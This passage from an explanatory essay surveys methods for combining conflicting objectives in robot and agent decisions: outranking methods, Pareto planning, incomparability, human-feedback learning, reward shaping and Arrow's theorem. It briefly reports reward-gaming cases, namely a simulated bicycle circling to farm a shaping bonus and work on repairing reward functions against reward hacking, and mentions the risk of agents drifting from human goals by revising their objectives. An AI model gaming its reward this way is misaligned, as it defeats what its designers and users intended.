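- *Discordance* measures the objection. If b is better than a on any criterion by more than a *veto threshold*, a does not outrank b, however much support it has on the others.

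Suppose the baker gives the score a weight of 0.6 and the net return a weight of 0.4, requires a concordance of at least 0.6, and sets a veto so that no round can outrank one that earns over 25 euros more. B outranks C because it scores higher and earns only 15 euros less. A and B both outrank D. The veto stops A from outranking B, which earns 35 euros more. B cannot outrank A either, because it is better only on net return, which gives it a concordance of 0.4. The robot can therefore drop C and D, but it cannot choose between A and B.

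With a veto threshold of 40 euros, A outranks B and B outranks C, but A doesn't outrank C, because it earns 50 euros less than C. So outranking isn't always transitive, and when it isn't, it doesn't give a ranking.

This method never converts points into euros. The weights work like votes, so B's lead of four points over C counts no more than a lead of a tenth of a point. *Differentially Private Rankings via Outranking Methods and Performance Data Aggregation* (2025) calls the model non-compensatory, since a good result on one criterion cannot make up for a poor one on another. Only the order of the scores matters in the baker's case, as it does with a minimum net return.

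A sharp threshold is awkward, though, because a single euro can trigger the veto. ELECTRE III, a later version, makes the change gradual. It ignores differences below an *indifference threshold* and treats those above a *preference threshold* as clear. The discordance d then rises from 0 at the preference threshold to 1 at the veto threshold. If no criterion's discordance exceeds the concordance c, the *credibility* of the claim is simply c. Otherwise it is

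credibility = c × Π (1 − dⱼ)/(1 − c)

where the product runs over the criteria j whose discordance exceeds c. Suppose the preference threshold for net return is 10 euros and the veto threshold is 50. A earns 35 euros less than B, so the discordance is 25/40, or 0.625. The concordance is 0.6, and the credibility comes to 0.6 × 0.375/0.4, or about 0.56. The analyst also has to choose a cut-off, commonly between 0.5 and 1. A outranks B if the cut-off is 0.55 but not if it is 0.6.

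ELECTRE adds little when there are only two criteria. If the heavier criterion's weight reaches the threshold alone, that criterion decides every comparison unless a veto applies. When that criterion is the score, this is close to putting the score first and limiting how much money the robot may give up for it. If neither weight reaches the threshold alone, one round must match or beat another on both scales to outrank it, which is the dominance test again. The method would be more useful if the baker scored courtesy, noise and punctuality separately, because different groups of criteria could then form a majority.

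### PROMETHEE

PROMETHEE, which dates from the early 1980s, also compares options in pairs but can turn the results into a full ranking. *The SMAA-PROMETHEE methods* (2013) gives the standard definitions. For each criterion j, a *preference function* Pⱼ(a, b) converts the difference between a and b into a degree of preference for a, from 0 to 1. The overall preference for a over b is

π(a, b) = Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(a, b)

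The *positive flow* φ⁺(a) is the average of π(a, b) over all the other options b, and the *negative flow* φ⁻(a) is the average of π(b, a). The *net flow* is the difference, φ(a) = φ⁺(a) − φ⁻(a).

With the simplest preference function, P is 1 if a is better on the criterion by any amount and 0 otherwise. At equal weights, B gets 1 against D, which it beats on both scales, and 0.5 against each of A and C. Its positive flow is therefore 2/3.

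| Trajectory | Positive flow | Negative flow | Net flow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.33 | **0.33** |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 |

PROMETHEE II ranks the options by net flow, so B comes first and A and C tie. PROMETHEE I uses the two flows separately and leaves a pair of options incomparable if the flows rank them in opposite orders. Here it treats A and C as equally good because both their flows match, even though the baker likes one of these rounds best and the other least. With this preference function and no ties on any criterion, each option's two flows always add up to 1, so PROMETHEE I never leaves a pair incomparable.

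B ranks second on both scales, so its net flow is 0.33 whatever the weights. A overtakes B if the score's weight is above two thirds, and C overtakes B if that weight is below one third. As with ELECTRE, the weights are not exchange rates and don't depend on the units, and only the order of the scores matters.

The drawback is that a lead of one cent counts as much as a lead of 50 euros. A designer can choose a preference function that rises gradually with the difference, but then the size of the differences matters again. If P rises linearly from 0 at no difference to 1 at the full range of the scale, the net flows rank the options exactly as a weighted sum of range-normalised values would. Net flows also depend on the performances of all the options, as *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs* (2026) sets out, so adding a round can reverse the order of two others.

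### PROMETHEE in a household agent

*ValuePilot* uses PROMETHEE to rank a household agent's possible actions. The user rates the importance of six values (curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness) from 0 to 1. A neural network reads a description of the situation and estimates, from −1 to 1, how well each action fits each value. It was trained on scenarios that GPT-4 wrote and scored and four reviewers checked. The system adjusts the estimates for the user's ratings and the situation, then calculates net flows with weights based on the ratings.

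To test *ValuePilot*, the developers asked 40 people to rate the six values and rank the possible actions in 11 household scenarios. They measured how much two rankings overlapped in their top one, top two and so on, then averaged the results. *ValuePilot*'s rankings overlapped with people's own by 73.2% on average, compared with 69.2% for GPT-5, which was given two other participants' ratings and rankings as examples. *ValuePilot* picked the person's first choice 46.1% of the time and GPT-5 38.0%. These leads are modest, and random rankings would average over 50% on the overlap measure because the complete lists always overlap fully. The developers also told participants to let their stated values guide their rankings, which favours a system built on those values.

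The outranking method itself seems to have contributed little. When the developers replaced PROMETHEE with the analytic hierarchy process, another standard ranking method, the overlap was 72.9%, which is within the margin of error. It fell to 61.1% when they left out the users' ratings. *ValuePilot*'s preference function is also nearly a straight line over the differences that can occur, so its net flows are close to a weighted sum. (Multi-attribute utility theory, which normally means a weighted sum, reached only 67.1%, so the developers presumably prepared the scores differently for it.)

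All six values are on the same scale, from −1 to 1, and the agent has no separate reward or cost. To include the baker's euros, a designer would have to decide what net return counts as a 1.

### Leaving the choice to the user

A planner can also find all the undominated trajectories and let the user choose. Amorese and Lahijanian (2023), in *Optimal Cost-Preference Trade-off Planning with Multiple Temporal Tasks*, developed this approach for robots with several jobs. Their motivating example is a robot cook that saves time by preparing several dishes at once, but whose customers expect their food in the order they asked for it.

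For each trajectory, the planner records the robot's cumulative cost when it finishes task 1, task 2 and so on. The user expresses a preference by supplying a *preference function* μ (unrelated to PROMETHEE's), which turns this list into one number, the preference cost, where lower is better. Suppose the user wants three tasks done in order and the robot finishes them at costs of 20, 5 and 10. In the right order, the list would be 5, 10 and 20. The first task is 15 units late and the others are early, so μ is 15.

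The preference cost must never fall as a trajectory gets longer, so that the planner can discard partial plans that exceed a limit, as it does with a budget. This rules out some preferences that a baker might have, such as forgiving a rude delivery if the robot makes up for it on the next one.

A user who already knows how much preference cost is acceptable can ask for a single plan. The planner uses a version of A∗ search, which works as follows:

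1. Take the partial plan with the lowest sum of its cost so far and an optimistic estimate of the cost still to come.
2. Stop if it completes all the tasks.
3. Otherwise, extend it by every possible action.
4. Discard any extension whose preference cost exceeds the limit.
5. Discard any extension that reaches a state at no lower cost than an earlier partial plan did.

Amorese and Lahijanian state that this search always finds the lowest-cost plan within the limit, but step 5 can discard that plan. Suppose one partial plan reaches a state with a cost of 10 and a preference cost of 8, while another reaches the same state with a cost of 11 and a preference cost of 5. If the limit on preference cost is 10 and the remaining work adds 4 to both preference costs, only the second plan stays within the limit. The search has already discarded it because its cost is higher.

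An adapted version of BOA∗, a search algorithm for two objectives, can find the whole Pareto front. It would keep both partial plans in this example because neither dominates the other. The front can include unsupported options, which no weighted sum selects.

In one simulation, a delivery robot has five tasks, such as taking groceries to one customer and tacos to two others. The lowest-cost plan combines the errands, while the most preferred plan finishes them in the requested order. The plans in between combine more of the errands as the preference cost rises. In another test, a robot arm has to clean and put away two blocks, preferably the blue one first, but the pink one is lying on top of it. The lowest-cost plan deals with the pink block first, while the preferred plan moves it aside to reach the blue one.

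The search is slow because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Amorese and Lahijanian speed it up with a simple estimate of the remaining cost. They calculate the lowest cost of finishing each remaining task on its own and take the largest of these. This estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, because finishing all the tasks costs at least as much as finishing any one of them. The table gives average running times in seconds over 100 random problems on a ten-by-ten grid.

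| Tasks | One plan, no estimate | One plan, with estimate | Whole front, no estimate | Whole front, with estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.0075 | 0.041 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 8.99 | 0.475 | 10.2 | 1.98 |
| 8 | 1,390 | 36.5 | 1,860 | 348 |

The abstract mentions speed-ups of up to two orders of magnitude, but the largest in these results is about 38 times for a single plan and about five times for the whole front. With eight tasks and the estimate, finding the whole front takes nearly ten times as long as finding one plan. The extra time is worthwhile if the user will look at the alternatives. The baker can easily compare A, B and C, but would probably not want to read 70 rounds before the shop opens.

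### Choosing from the front without asking each time

A robot that does the same job every day can't keep asking the user what they prefer. In *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama and colleagues, 2024), the user describes the desired outcome once, before the robot starts work, by giving a target for each cost and a spread around it, as a normal distribution. Because the robot doesn't know the costs at first, it repeatedly estimates the Pareto front, chooses a plan from it, carries it out and updates its estimates. It favours plans whose likely costs fit the user's distribution and plans that would reveal more about the costs. A wider spread gives the robot more room to explore.

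The target affects only the choice among plans that the robot believes are undominated. This matters because users don't know in advance what is possible. If a user asks for a round that takes 90 minutes and the robot can do equally well in 70, choosing the plan nearest the target would waste 20 minutes.

A simulated Mars rover collects samples and must trade time against radiation, with a target of 90 minutes and 6 micrograys. On its third trip it still knew only routes through sand, which forced it to stop and wash. By the 35th trip it had roughly learned the true front, and by the 150th it usually chose the preferred trade-off. In 750 random grid worlds, a moderate spread tended to give better plans and a better estimate of the front than choosing at random, TOPSIS or a weighted sum. With a narrow spread, the robot learned only part of the front. Choosing a plan this way took 0.61 seconds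 on average, while the other methods took less than a thousandth of a second.

Amorese and colleagues object to methods that measure distances across objectives, because switching from seconds to milliseconds can change the chosen plan. Their method avoids this because the user's standard deviations change along with the unit. But those standard deviations also set an exchange rate between objectives. The rover's user chose standard deviations of about 12 minutes and 8 micrograys, so missing the target by 12 minutes counts about as much as missing it by 8 micrograys. The user's standard deviations seem a better source for a common unit than the spread of the available plans, as long as the user understands how they affect the choice of plan.

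The thesis chapter *Identifying and addressing dilemmas with contextualized user preferences* describes an agent that learns a separate score for each action under each moral value, because an average would hide conflicts. For example, an action that scores 0.5 on both of two values has the same average as one that scores 1 and 0. The agent takes an action if it is clearly best, and asks the user only when it faces a dilemma. It reuses the answer whenever the same context comes up. Context matters because a household might, for example, put comfort before cost in winter but not in summer. The agent has to learn the scores well before it starts asking, since a poor estimate can make a dominated action look like a real alternative.

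### When neither option is better

Leaving the choice to the user assumes that the user can make it. Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student found neither option better, but it would be odd to say that he found them equally good.

Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to separate the two cases. Suppose the baker has no preference between A and C. If they were equally good, a version of A that earned one more euro would be better than C. If the baker still has no preference after that improvement, A and C weren't equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) calls such options incommensurable, using the word for what Chang calls incomparable.

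The test establishes that the options are incomparable only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways they can compare. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* makes this assumption, known as the *trichotomy thesis*. Chang rejects it and argues for a fourth relation, *parity*. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good.

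The baker's rounds can illustrate Chang's argument. A is clearly better than a round as rude as C that earns only 5 euros, so the two are comparable. Raising the rude round's earnings one euro at a time to 70 turns it into C. If one euro can never turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, A and C must be comparable too. If the small-improvement test has ruled out the three usual relations, they must be on a par.

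But the same kind of reasoning can also lead to a conclusion that contradicts the baker's lack of preference. If one euro could never stop A from being better, then A would be better than C. Anyone who accepts Chang's argument therefore has to explain why small steps preserve comparability but not superiority.

### What weighted sums and Pareto fronts leave out

Wang argues that neither a weighted sum nor a Pareto front can identify a hard choice. A weighted sum gives each option a single number, so an agent that uses it will treat two rounds as equally good or rank one above the other, even if the baker would do neither. At 50/7 euros per point, for example, A and C have the same total, and A would rank higher if it earned one more euro.

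A Pareto front has a different problem, which is that it includes both A and C whether the baker finds them incomparable, is indifferent between them, or strongly prefers A. Wang gives the example of a choice between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Neither bundle dominates the other, whether a shopper finds them equally good or cannot compare them.

If someone picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday, they may prefer Lisbon, they may have picked arbitrarily, or they may have formed a preference while deciding. The choice looks the same in all three cases, so an agent that learns from people's choices and treats this one as a preference may learn a trade-off the person never made.

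Wang suggests giving the agent several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when they favor different options. Suppose the baker thinks any rate from 5 to 9 euros per point is reasonable. C beats A by 80 to 65 at a rate of 5, and A beats C by 101 to 88 at a rate of 9. One more euro for A doesn't change either result, so this method gives the same result as the small-improvement test. A would have to earn more than 35 euros to win at every rate. The limitation therefore comes from using a single set of weights, and using a range of exchange rates removes it. Wang hasn't tested the idea on a real agent.

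The hard choice between A and C doesn't matter while B is available, since B beats both at all these rates. If the hard choice is between the best options, the robot can ask the baker or pick at random. Wang considers a random pick fine for a holiday but not for a decision like the student's. Chang favours handing hard choices to people, and Wang replies that this won't work for a car that has to act at once. An agent could also settle hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do. Wang doubts that current systems can do this and sees a risk that their goals would drift from ours.

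### Whether hard choices are only a lack of knowledge

*Epistemicists* hold that either one option is better or the two are equally good, and we just don't know which. On this view, the baker's true rate might be 7.3 euros per point, in which case A is slightly better than C. An extra euro makes no difference to the baker because the baker's uncertainty is much larger than a euro. The small-improvement test would then show only that the baker doesn't know how the options compare.

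Wang calls this a minority position and argues against it only briefly. Wang says Sartre's student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still find the choice hard. An epistemicist can accept this, because the student could know the consequences of each option without knowing how much they matter. But the epistemicist also has to explain what makes 7.3 the true rate when nothing the baker thinks or does points to it. An unknown true rate is easier to believe in for a moral question than for how much a baker likes a delivery round.

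The disagreement affects whether a robot should keep asking the baker questions. If the baker has a true rate but is unsure of it, the robot can assign probabilities to the possible rates and ask questions when the answers are worth the trouble. If there is no true rate, those probabilities don't refer to anything, and further questions may not help. The baker's behaviour may not reveal which is the case. If the baker comes to prefer A after a week's thought, an epistemicist can say that the baker discovered the preference, and Wang can say that the baker formed it.

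### Learning from "incomparable" answers

Instead of inferring hard choices from weights, a designer can let people report them. Drago and colleagues, whose framework allows "incomparable" as an answer when someone compares two trajectories, also propose a model for learning from such answers. It assumes that each trajectory has a hidden utility on each of d objectives. If δ is the list of differences in utility between the first trajectory and the second, each answer gets a score:

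- first is better: half the sum of the differences in δ
- second is better: minus half that sum
- equally good: a constant α
- incomparable: γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) + β

Here γ measures how sensitive the person is to conflict between objectives, and β measures how readily they answer "incomparable" in general. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For example, suppose there are two objectives, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.7. If the first trajectory is 3 units better on both objectives, the person prefers it with 84% probability. If it is 3 units better on one and 3 units worse on the other, they answer "incomparable" with 81% probability. If the trajectories don't differ on either objective, the most likely answer is "equally good", at 48%.

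The model still adds the differences in utility into a total. This sum makes sense only if a unit of one objective's utility is worth a unit of the other's, so the learned utilities already include an exchange rate. The "incomparable" answers add information about how far apart the two trajectories are on each objective.

Allowing "incomparable" answers makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets some basic requirements has a convex loss function, meaning a function with no false minima where a learning algorithm can get stuck. This is because swapping two incomparable trajectories gives the same answer, so we can't tell from the data which is better on which objective. If an algorithm does get stuck, the bound on its error includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. With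 two objectives, a slower procedure can find the best solution.

How much the answers reveal also depends on the number of objectives. With two, the answers determine the utilities except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. The baker's robot could work out which is which because it already knows the net return. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same answers equally well. With four or more, the model also does not guarantee that a clear preference is more likely than "incomparable" when one trajectory is better on every objective.

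Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory in a small simulated grid world, without human answers. Wang doubts that ordinary respondents can reliably tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty, and thinks that relying on trained experts instead would make the data unrepresentative. A designer could ask for further comparisons instead of asking respondents to label their answers. If the baker can't choose between A and C, the robot could offer A with one more euro against C, and then C with one more euro against A. An indifferent baker should take the improved round both times, whereas one who finds the rounds incomparable should still be unable to choose. An uncertain baker might also hesitate, so the follow-up can rule out indifference but not uncertainty.

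## Treating the user's numbers as guidance about the reward

The baker's 9 for round A may express a taste for courteous deliveries. It may instead be a prediction, if the baker cares only about the takings and expects courteous rounds to earn the most. The robot then has only the net return to maximise, and the scores are useful because it doesn't yet know what each round earns. Once it has run every round often enough to find out, it can ignore the scores. Nobody has to say how many euros a point is worth, because the points aren't part of what the robot maximises.

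On this view, the robot should end up running C, which earns 70 euros. The baker's scores would lead it to favour A at first, but it would correct this mistake through experience.

### Learning from a trainer

*Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) builds on Knox and Stone's earlier method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). In TAMER, a human trainer watches the agent and gives positive or negative signals. The agent uses these signals to learn a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the signal for taking action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already taken long-term effects into account.

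Rewards from the environment often come late. A chess program may get no reward until the game ends, and it then has to work out which moves deserve the credit. Human trainers respond within moments, but they make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone therefore regard human feedback as rich in information but flawed, and the environment's reward as poor in information but flawless. They treat the reward as flawless because they use it to define the best behaviour. For the baker, this assumption gives money priority from the start.

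In earlier tests, TAMER agents learned quickly, but many agents that learned from the reward overtook them later. Knox and Stone wanted both advantages, so they tried eight ways of giving a reward-learning agent a trained model Ĥ. The task was mountain car, in which the agent must rock a car back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out, and loses one point per time step. They used two of the models trained by 19 people, a typical one and the best one.

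Four of the eight techniques beat learning from the reward alone. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone tested these four again on mountain car and on cart pole, where a cart moves to keep a pole upright. They counted a technique as fully successful if it beat both the reward-only agent and the TAMER-only agent, in total reward over the run and in performance at the end. Describing the four techniques requires the *action value* Q(s, a), the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s.

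| Technique | Use of the human model | Criteria met, mountain car | Cart pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward shaping | Add βĤ to the reward | 3 of 4 | No significant change from reward alone |
| Q augmentation | Add βĤ to Q when choosing and when learning | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Action biasing | Add βĤ to Q only when choosing | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Control sharing | With probability β, take the action Ĥ rates highest | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

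These results are for the best weight β tried for each technique. In practice a designer has to pick β without such a search, so Knox and Stone also compared the techniques' performance at their worst settings, the width of their range of useful settings, and whether the same settings worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation and then reward shaping. Knox and Stone conclude that feedback helps most when it directly affects what the agent tries, and least when it changes what the agent learns from the result.

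Control sharing also suits two scales that share no unit. It uses only the action Ĥ rates highest, so the size of the trainer's numbers doesn't matter, and β is a probability. Action biasing adds the two scales, so the right β depends on the unit of the trainer's signals. But β shrinks after every episode, by 2% in the 2010 experiments, so about 13% of it is left after 100 episodes. A badly chosen β can therefore waste the agent's time, but it doesn't make the agent permanently give up reward for approval.

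Knox and Stone also let the trainer step in while the agent was learning from the reward. The weight on Ĥ rose in situations similar to those where the trainer had recently given feedback, and it faded elsewhere. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than learning from the reward alone, and even the weakest combination earned almost twice as much. The evidence is thin because one of the two researchers did the training and each condition had only three runs.

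### Why a potential leaves the best policy unchanged

Fading is one way to keep advice from changing the final policy. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found another in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The designer gives every state s a *potential* Φ(s), a guess at how promising the state is. Moving from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

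where γ again makes later rewards count for less. Let rₜ be the ordinary reward, minus any cost, at step t. The total for a trajectory that ends after T steps is

Σₜ γᵗ[rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = Σₜ γᵗrₜ + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

All the potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term is the same for every trajectory from the same start, so it can't change how those trajectories rank.

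Suppose the robot takes the baker's score for a round as the potential at the round's halfway point, the potential of the bakery at the start is 5, and γ is 1.

| Trajectory | Net return | Extra at halfway point | Extra at end | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | +4 | −9 | 15 |
| B | 55 | +1 | −6 | 50 |
| C | 70 | −3 | −2 | **65** |
| D | 40 | 0 | −5 | 35 |

Every total is 5 lower than the net return. If the baker scores out of 1,000, every total is 500 lower and C still has the highest total. The extra reward on the way encourages the robot to try A, but the same amount is subtracted at the end.

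The potential of final states must be zero to keep the baker's liking out of the total. If each round instead kept its score as its final potential, its total would be its net return plus its score minus 5. This adds the two scales together, so the best round would again depend on the unit.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that other kinds of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards the goal, it can go one step forward and one step back forever, gaining 1 point each time. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, the step back loses an extra 3 points, so each loop loses 2 points overall. Randløv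 and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point.

Units can still affect how long learning takes. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with a potential makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential added to its action values. A potential is therefore a first guess at the reward to come. If the baker's guesses go as high as 900 and the rounds earn at most 70 euros, the robot starts with large overestimates that it has to unlearn.

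### Advice about actions

People often have opinions about actions rather than states. Knox and Stone found that turning Ĥ into a potential over states had little effect. They suspect that trainers' signals mostly concern which action is better in a given state. A potential can also depend on actions, with F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), where a′ is the next action. The learned value of an action is then its true value minus its potential, so the agent must add the potential back before choosing an action.

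Suppose two turnings lead to returns of 70 and 55 euros, and the baker gives them potentials of 60 and 0. The learned values are the returns minus the potentials, 10 and 55, so a robot that compared them would take the worse turning because the baker gave the better one a higher potential. Adding the potentials back gives 70 and 55.

This correction is easy to get wrong. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any advice into a potential by learning it as the agent goes along. They argued that no correction was needed if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the agent has to add back the current potential, not the initial one. On a grid of four squares with advice to move away from the goal, the original method never settled on the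 best policy. The corrected method did, but good advice slowed it down.

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, PIES, is close to action biasing. It leaves the reward unchanged, learns the long-term value of following the advice separately, and adds that value to the action values with a weight that falls from 1 to 0. With PIES, the agent found the best policy despite bad advice and learned faster with good advice. However, Behboudian and colleagues faded bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50, having tried several settings for each. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune the fading this way.

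### Advice from language and vision models

Researchers also use AI models as advisers, whose scores are easy to collect but often wrong. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, gave pairs of images from a simulated robot arm to a small vision language model and asked which image was closer to the goal. They trained a scoring function on the model's answers and used it as a potential. For comparison, they added the same kind of learned score directly to the reward.

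The direct sum worked about as well as the potential when the task was opening a window or a microwave, but it led to worse policies for pressing a button, turning on a burner and flipping a light switch. The adviser's answers were right 48 to 75% of the time, depending on the task. In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the adviser with a program that always gave the wrong answer, and the agent still learned the task. They also kept the potential below 0.9 because reaching the goal earned 1, so they treated its scale as something that could affect learning.

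*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) has a language model estimate how close an agent is to its current subgoal and uses the estimate as a potential. In a three-state example, potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the reward changed the best policy's total from 0.90 to −5.05 but did not change which policy was best.

Their general proof has a gap, though. Each extra reward compares two states under the same subgoal, but the subgoal can change between rewards. When the agent has fetched a key and moves on to opening a door, the estimate may drop from 1 to 0.2, and the agent loses no reward for the drop. The potentials then no longer cancel, and the agent could be drawn to a useless subgoal. Measuring the new state's potential under the new subgoal would fix this. Their pilot study doesn't show whether the advice speeds up learning, because they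 switched off the extra reward to save computing time.

Many designers don't use potentials. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses bonuses written by a language model and acknowledges that they lack this guarantee. A bonus collected at every step can make the agent prefer longer trajectories, like the bicycle's.

### An espresso machine that the users want left on

All these guarantees protect the environment's reward from the user. That is desirable if the user's numbers are fallible tips, but not if the user wants something other than that reward. In *Learning from Conflicting MDP and Human Reinforcements*, Van Moffaert, De Hauwere and colleagues object that TAMER and similar methods assume the person and the reward have the same aim. A heating controller that only minimises energy use would rarely turn the heating on, and one that only maximises comfort would run it almost constantly.

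They tested the conflicting case with an office espresso machine. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-purpose Schedules* (2013) describes the study more fully. A small firm owned the machine and left it on day and night. For a month, the researchers used network activity to estimate when six employees were present, and the machine's power use to estimate when someone made coffee. They used these patterns to simulate working days in ten-minute steps. At each step, a learning agent could switch the machine on or off.

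The agent added a user reward to an energy penalty, making its total reward a weighted sum of conflicting objectives. For a user-oriented schedule, the user reward was +0.5 if someone wanted coffee while the machine was on and −0.4 if the machine was off and the person had to override the schedule. For an energy-oriented schedule, the values were +0.35 and −0.35.

| Schedule | Hours on | Cost per year (euros) | Manual overrides per day |
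| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on | 24 h | 578.56 | 0 |
| User-oriented | 8:00 to 16:00 | 192.86 | 1.2 |
| Energy-oriented | 8:00 to 10:50 | 68.25 | 2.1 |

The two learned schedules save about 67% and 88% of the cost. Overrides started at around ten a day, while the agent was still trying different hours, and then fell. They stay low even on the energy-oriented schedule because most people want their coffee in the morning.

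An agent that treated the overrides as tips about saving energy would gradually stop heeding them and leave the machine off all day. Van Moffaert and colleagues dismiss that schedule as having little or no value in real life. So the office needs an exchange rate between overrides and euros. If the overrides occur every day of the year, as is assumed for the electricity costs, the energy-oriented schedule saves 124.61 euros compared with the user-oriented one but causes about 329 more overrides, a saving of 38 cents per extra override. Leaving the machine on costs 88 cents for each override it avoids. The user-oriented schedule is therefore the best of the three if avoiding an override is worth between 38 and 88 cents.

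We can't tell from the study whether it is, because the researchers chose the user rewards themselves, and no employee said how annoying it was to wait just over a minute for the machine to warm up. Van Moffaert and colleagues also regard the weighted sum as provisional and say that the method of combining the two signals most needs further research.

### When the reward leaves something out

One can tell which case applies by asking the baker what would change the scores. Suppose the baker learns that C really does earn 70 euros. If the baker gave C a 2 because it looked unprofitable, the score would now go up, and the robot was right to treat the 2 as guidance about the reward. If the baker gave it a 2 because it annoys the neighbours, the score should stay low, and a robot that ran C anyway would be overruling the baker.

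There is a third possibility, which is that the baker cares only about money but the robot's figures are incomplete. Annoyed neighbours may buy their bread elsewhere next month, and the net return of a morning's round doesn't include that. The scores are then guidance about what the reward should have been. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the given reward as a rough version of the true one:

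true reward = given reward + correction

The agent learns the correction from people's preferences. The method favours corrections that lower the reward only where it is too high to fit those preferences, and otherwise leaves the given reward unchanged.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also adds a learned part to a reward that the designer supplies. Five volunteers answered 400 questions about which of two clips of a robot opening a window was better. The robot learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, an established method for learning from such comparisons. But the screen also showed each clip's total reward, which may have partly influenced the volunteers' answers.

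If the baker prefers B to C, the correction must lower C's return by at least 15 euros relative to B's. If the correction accounts for lost business, it is a prediction that the baker can check against next month's sales. But if the baker simply dislikes annoying people, sales figures can't confirm the 15 euros, because the correction then converts a preference into money.

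## What the scales allow, and whether other options should matter

If the baker simply dislikes annoying people, the robot again has two scales to combine. The methods for combining them differ in whether they meet two requirements. *Invariance* requires the ranking to stay the same when either scale is re-expressed in an allowed way, such as scoring out of 100 or counting in cents. *Independence* requires the order of two rounds to depend only on those two rounds, and not on what else the robot could do.

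Both requirements sound reasonable. Adding the raw numbers violates invariance, because the best round then depends on the scoring scale. Range normalisation satisfies invariance, but it uses the spread of all the available rounds, so a new round can change the order of two old ones. A theorem about voting explains why satisfying both is hard.

### Arrow's theorem with criteria instead of voters

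Social choice theory studies how to combine several people's preferences into one ranking. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions unless one person's preferences always prevail. Arrow considered methods that use only the order in which each person ranks the options. Amartya Sen later extended the result to methods that use numbers, such as utilities on an interval scale. d'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability*, point out that the same mathematics fits decisions with several objectives, so we can put criteria in place of people. The conditions are then:

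- *Universal domain*: the method produces a complete and transitive ranking whatever numbers the options have.
- *Pareto*: an option that is better on every criterion ranks higher.
- *Independence*: the order of two options depends only on their own numbers.
- *Invariance*: the ranking stays the same if someone multiplies all the values on one criterion by a positive constant or adds a constant to them, and does this separately for each criterion.

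With at least three options, any method that satisfies all four conditions has a *dictatorial* criterion. An option that is better on that criterion ranks higher, however much worse it is on the others.

The proof is short for two criteria. A preliminary step uses the first three conditions to establish that only a round's two numbers matter, not which round has them. Now compare A with B. A has three more points and B earns 35 euros more. Since we may stretch and shift each scale separately, we can turn the three points into seven and the 35 euros into 50, which gives the comparison of A with C. We can turn it into any other comparison in which one round has the higher score and the other has the higher return. The method must therefore decide all these comparisons in the same way, which leaves three possibilities:

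- The round with the higher score always wins, so the score is dictatorial.
- The round with the higher return always wins, so the return is dictatorial.
- The two rounds always tie. A then ties with B and also with D, so B ties with D. But B is better than D on both scales, which contradicts the Pareto condition.

D'Aspremont and Gevers first show that, for any number of criteria, the method must rank options by a weighted sum whenever the sums differ, because each criterion's zero can be chosen freely. They then show that only one weight can be above zero, because the units can also be chosen freely and changing them could otherwise reverse the order of the sums.

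A dictatorial criterion may leave ties for the others to break, so a strict lexicographic order satisfies all the conditions. It selects A or C but never B. Anyone who thinks B is a sensible compromise has to drop one of the conditions or give the robot more information.

### Ways around the theorem

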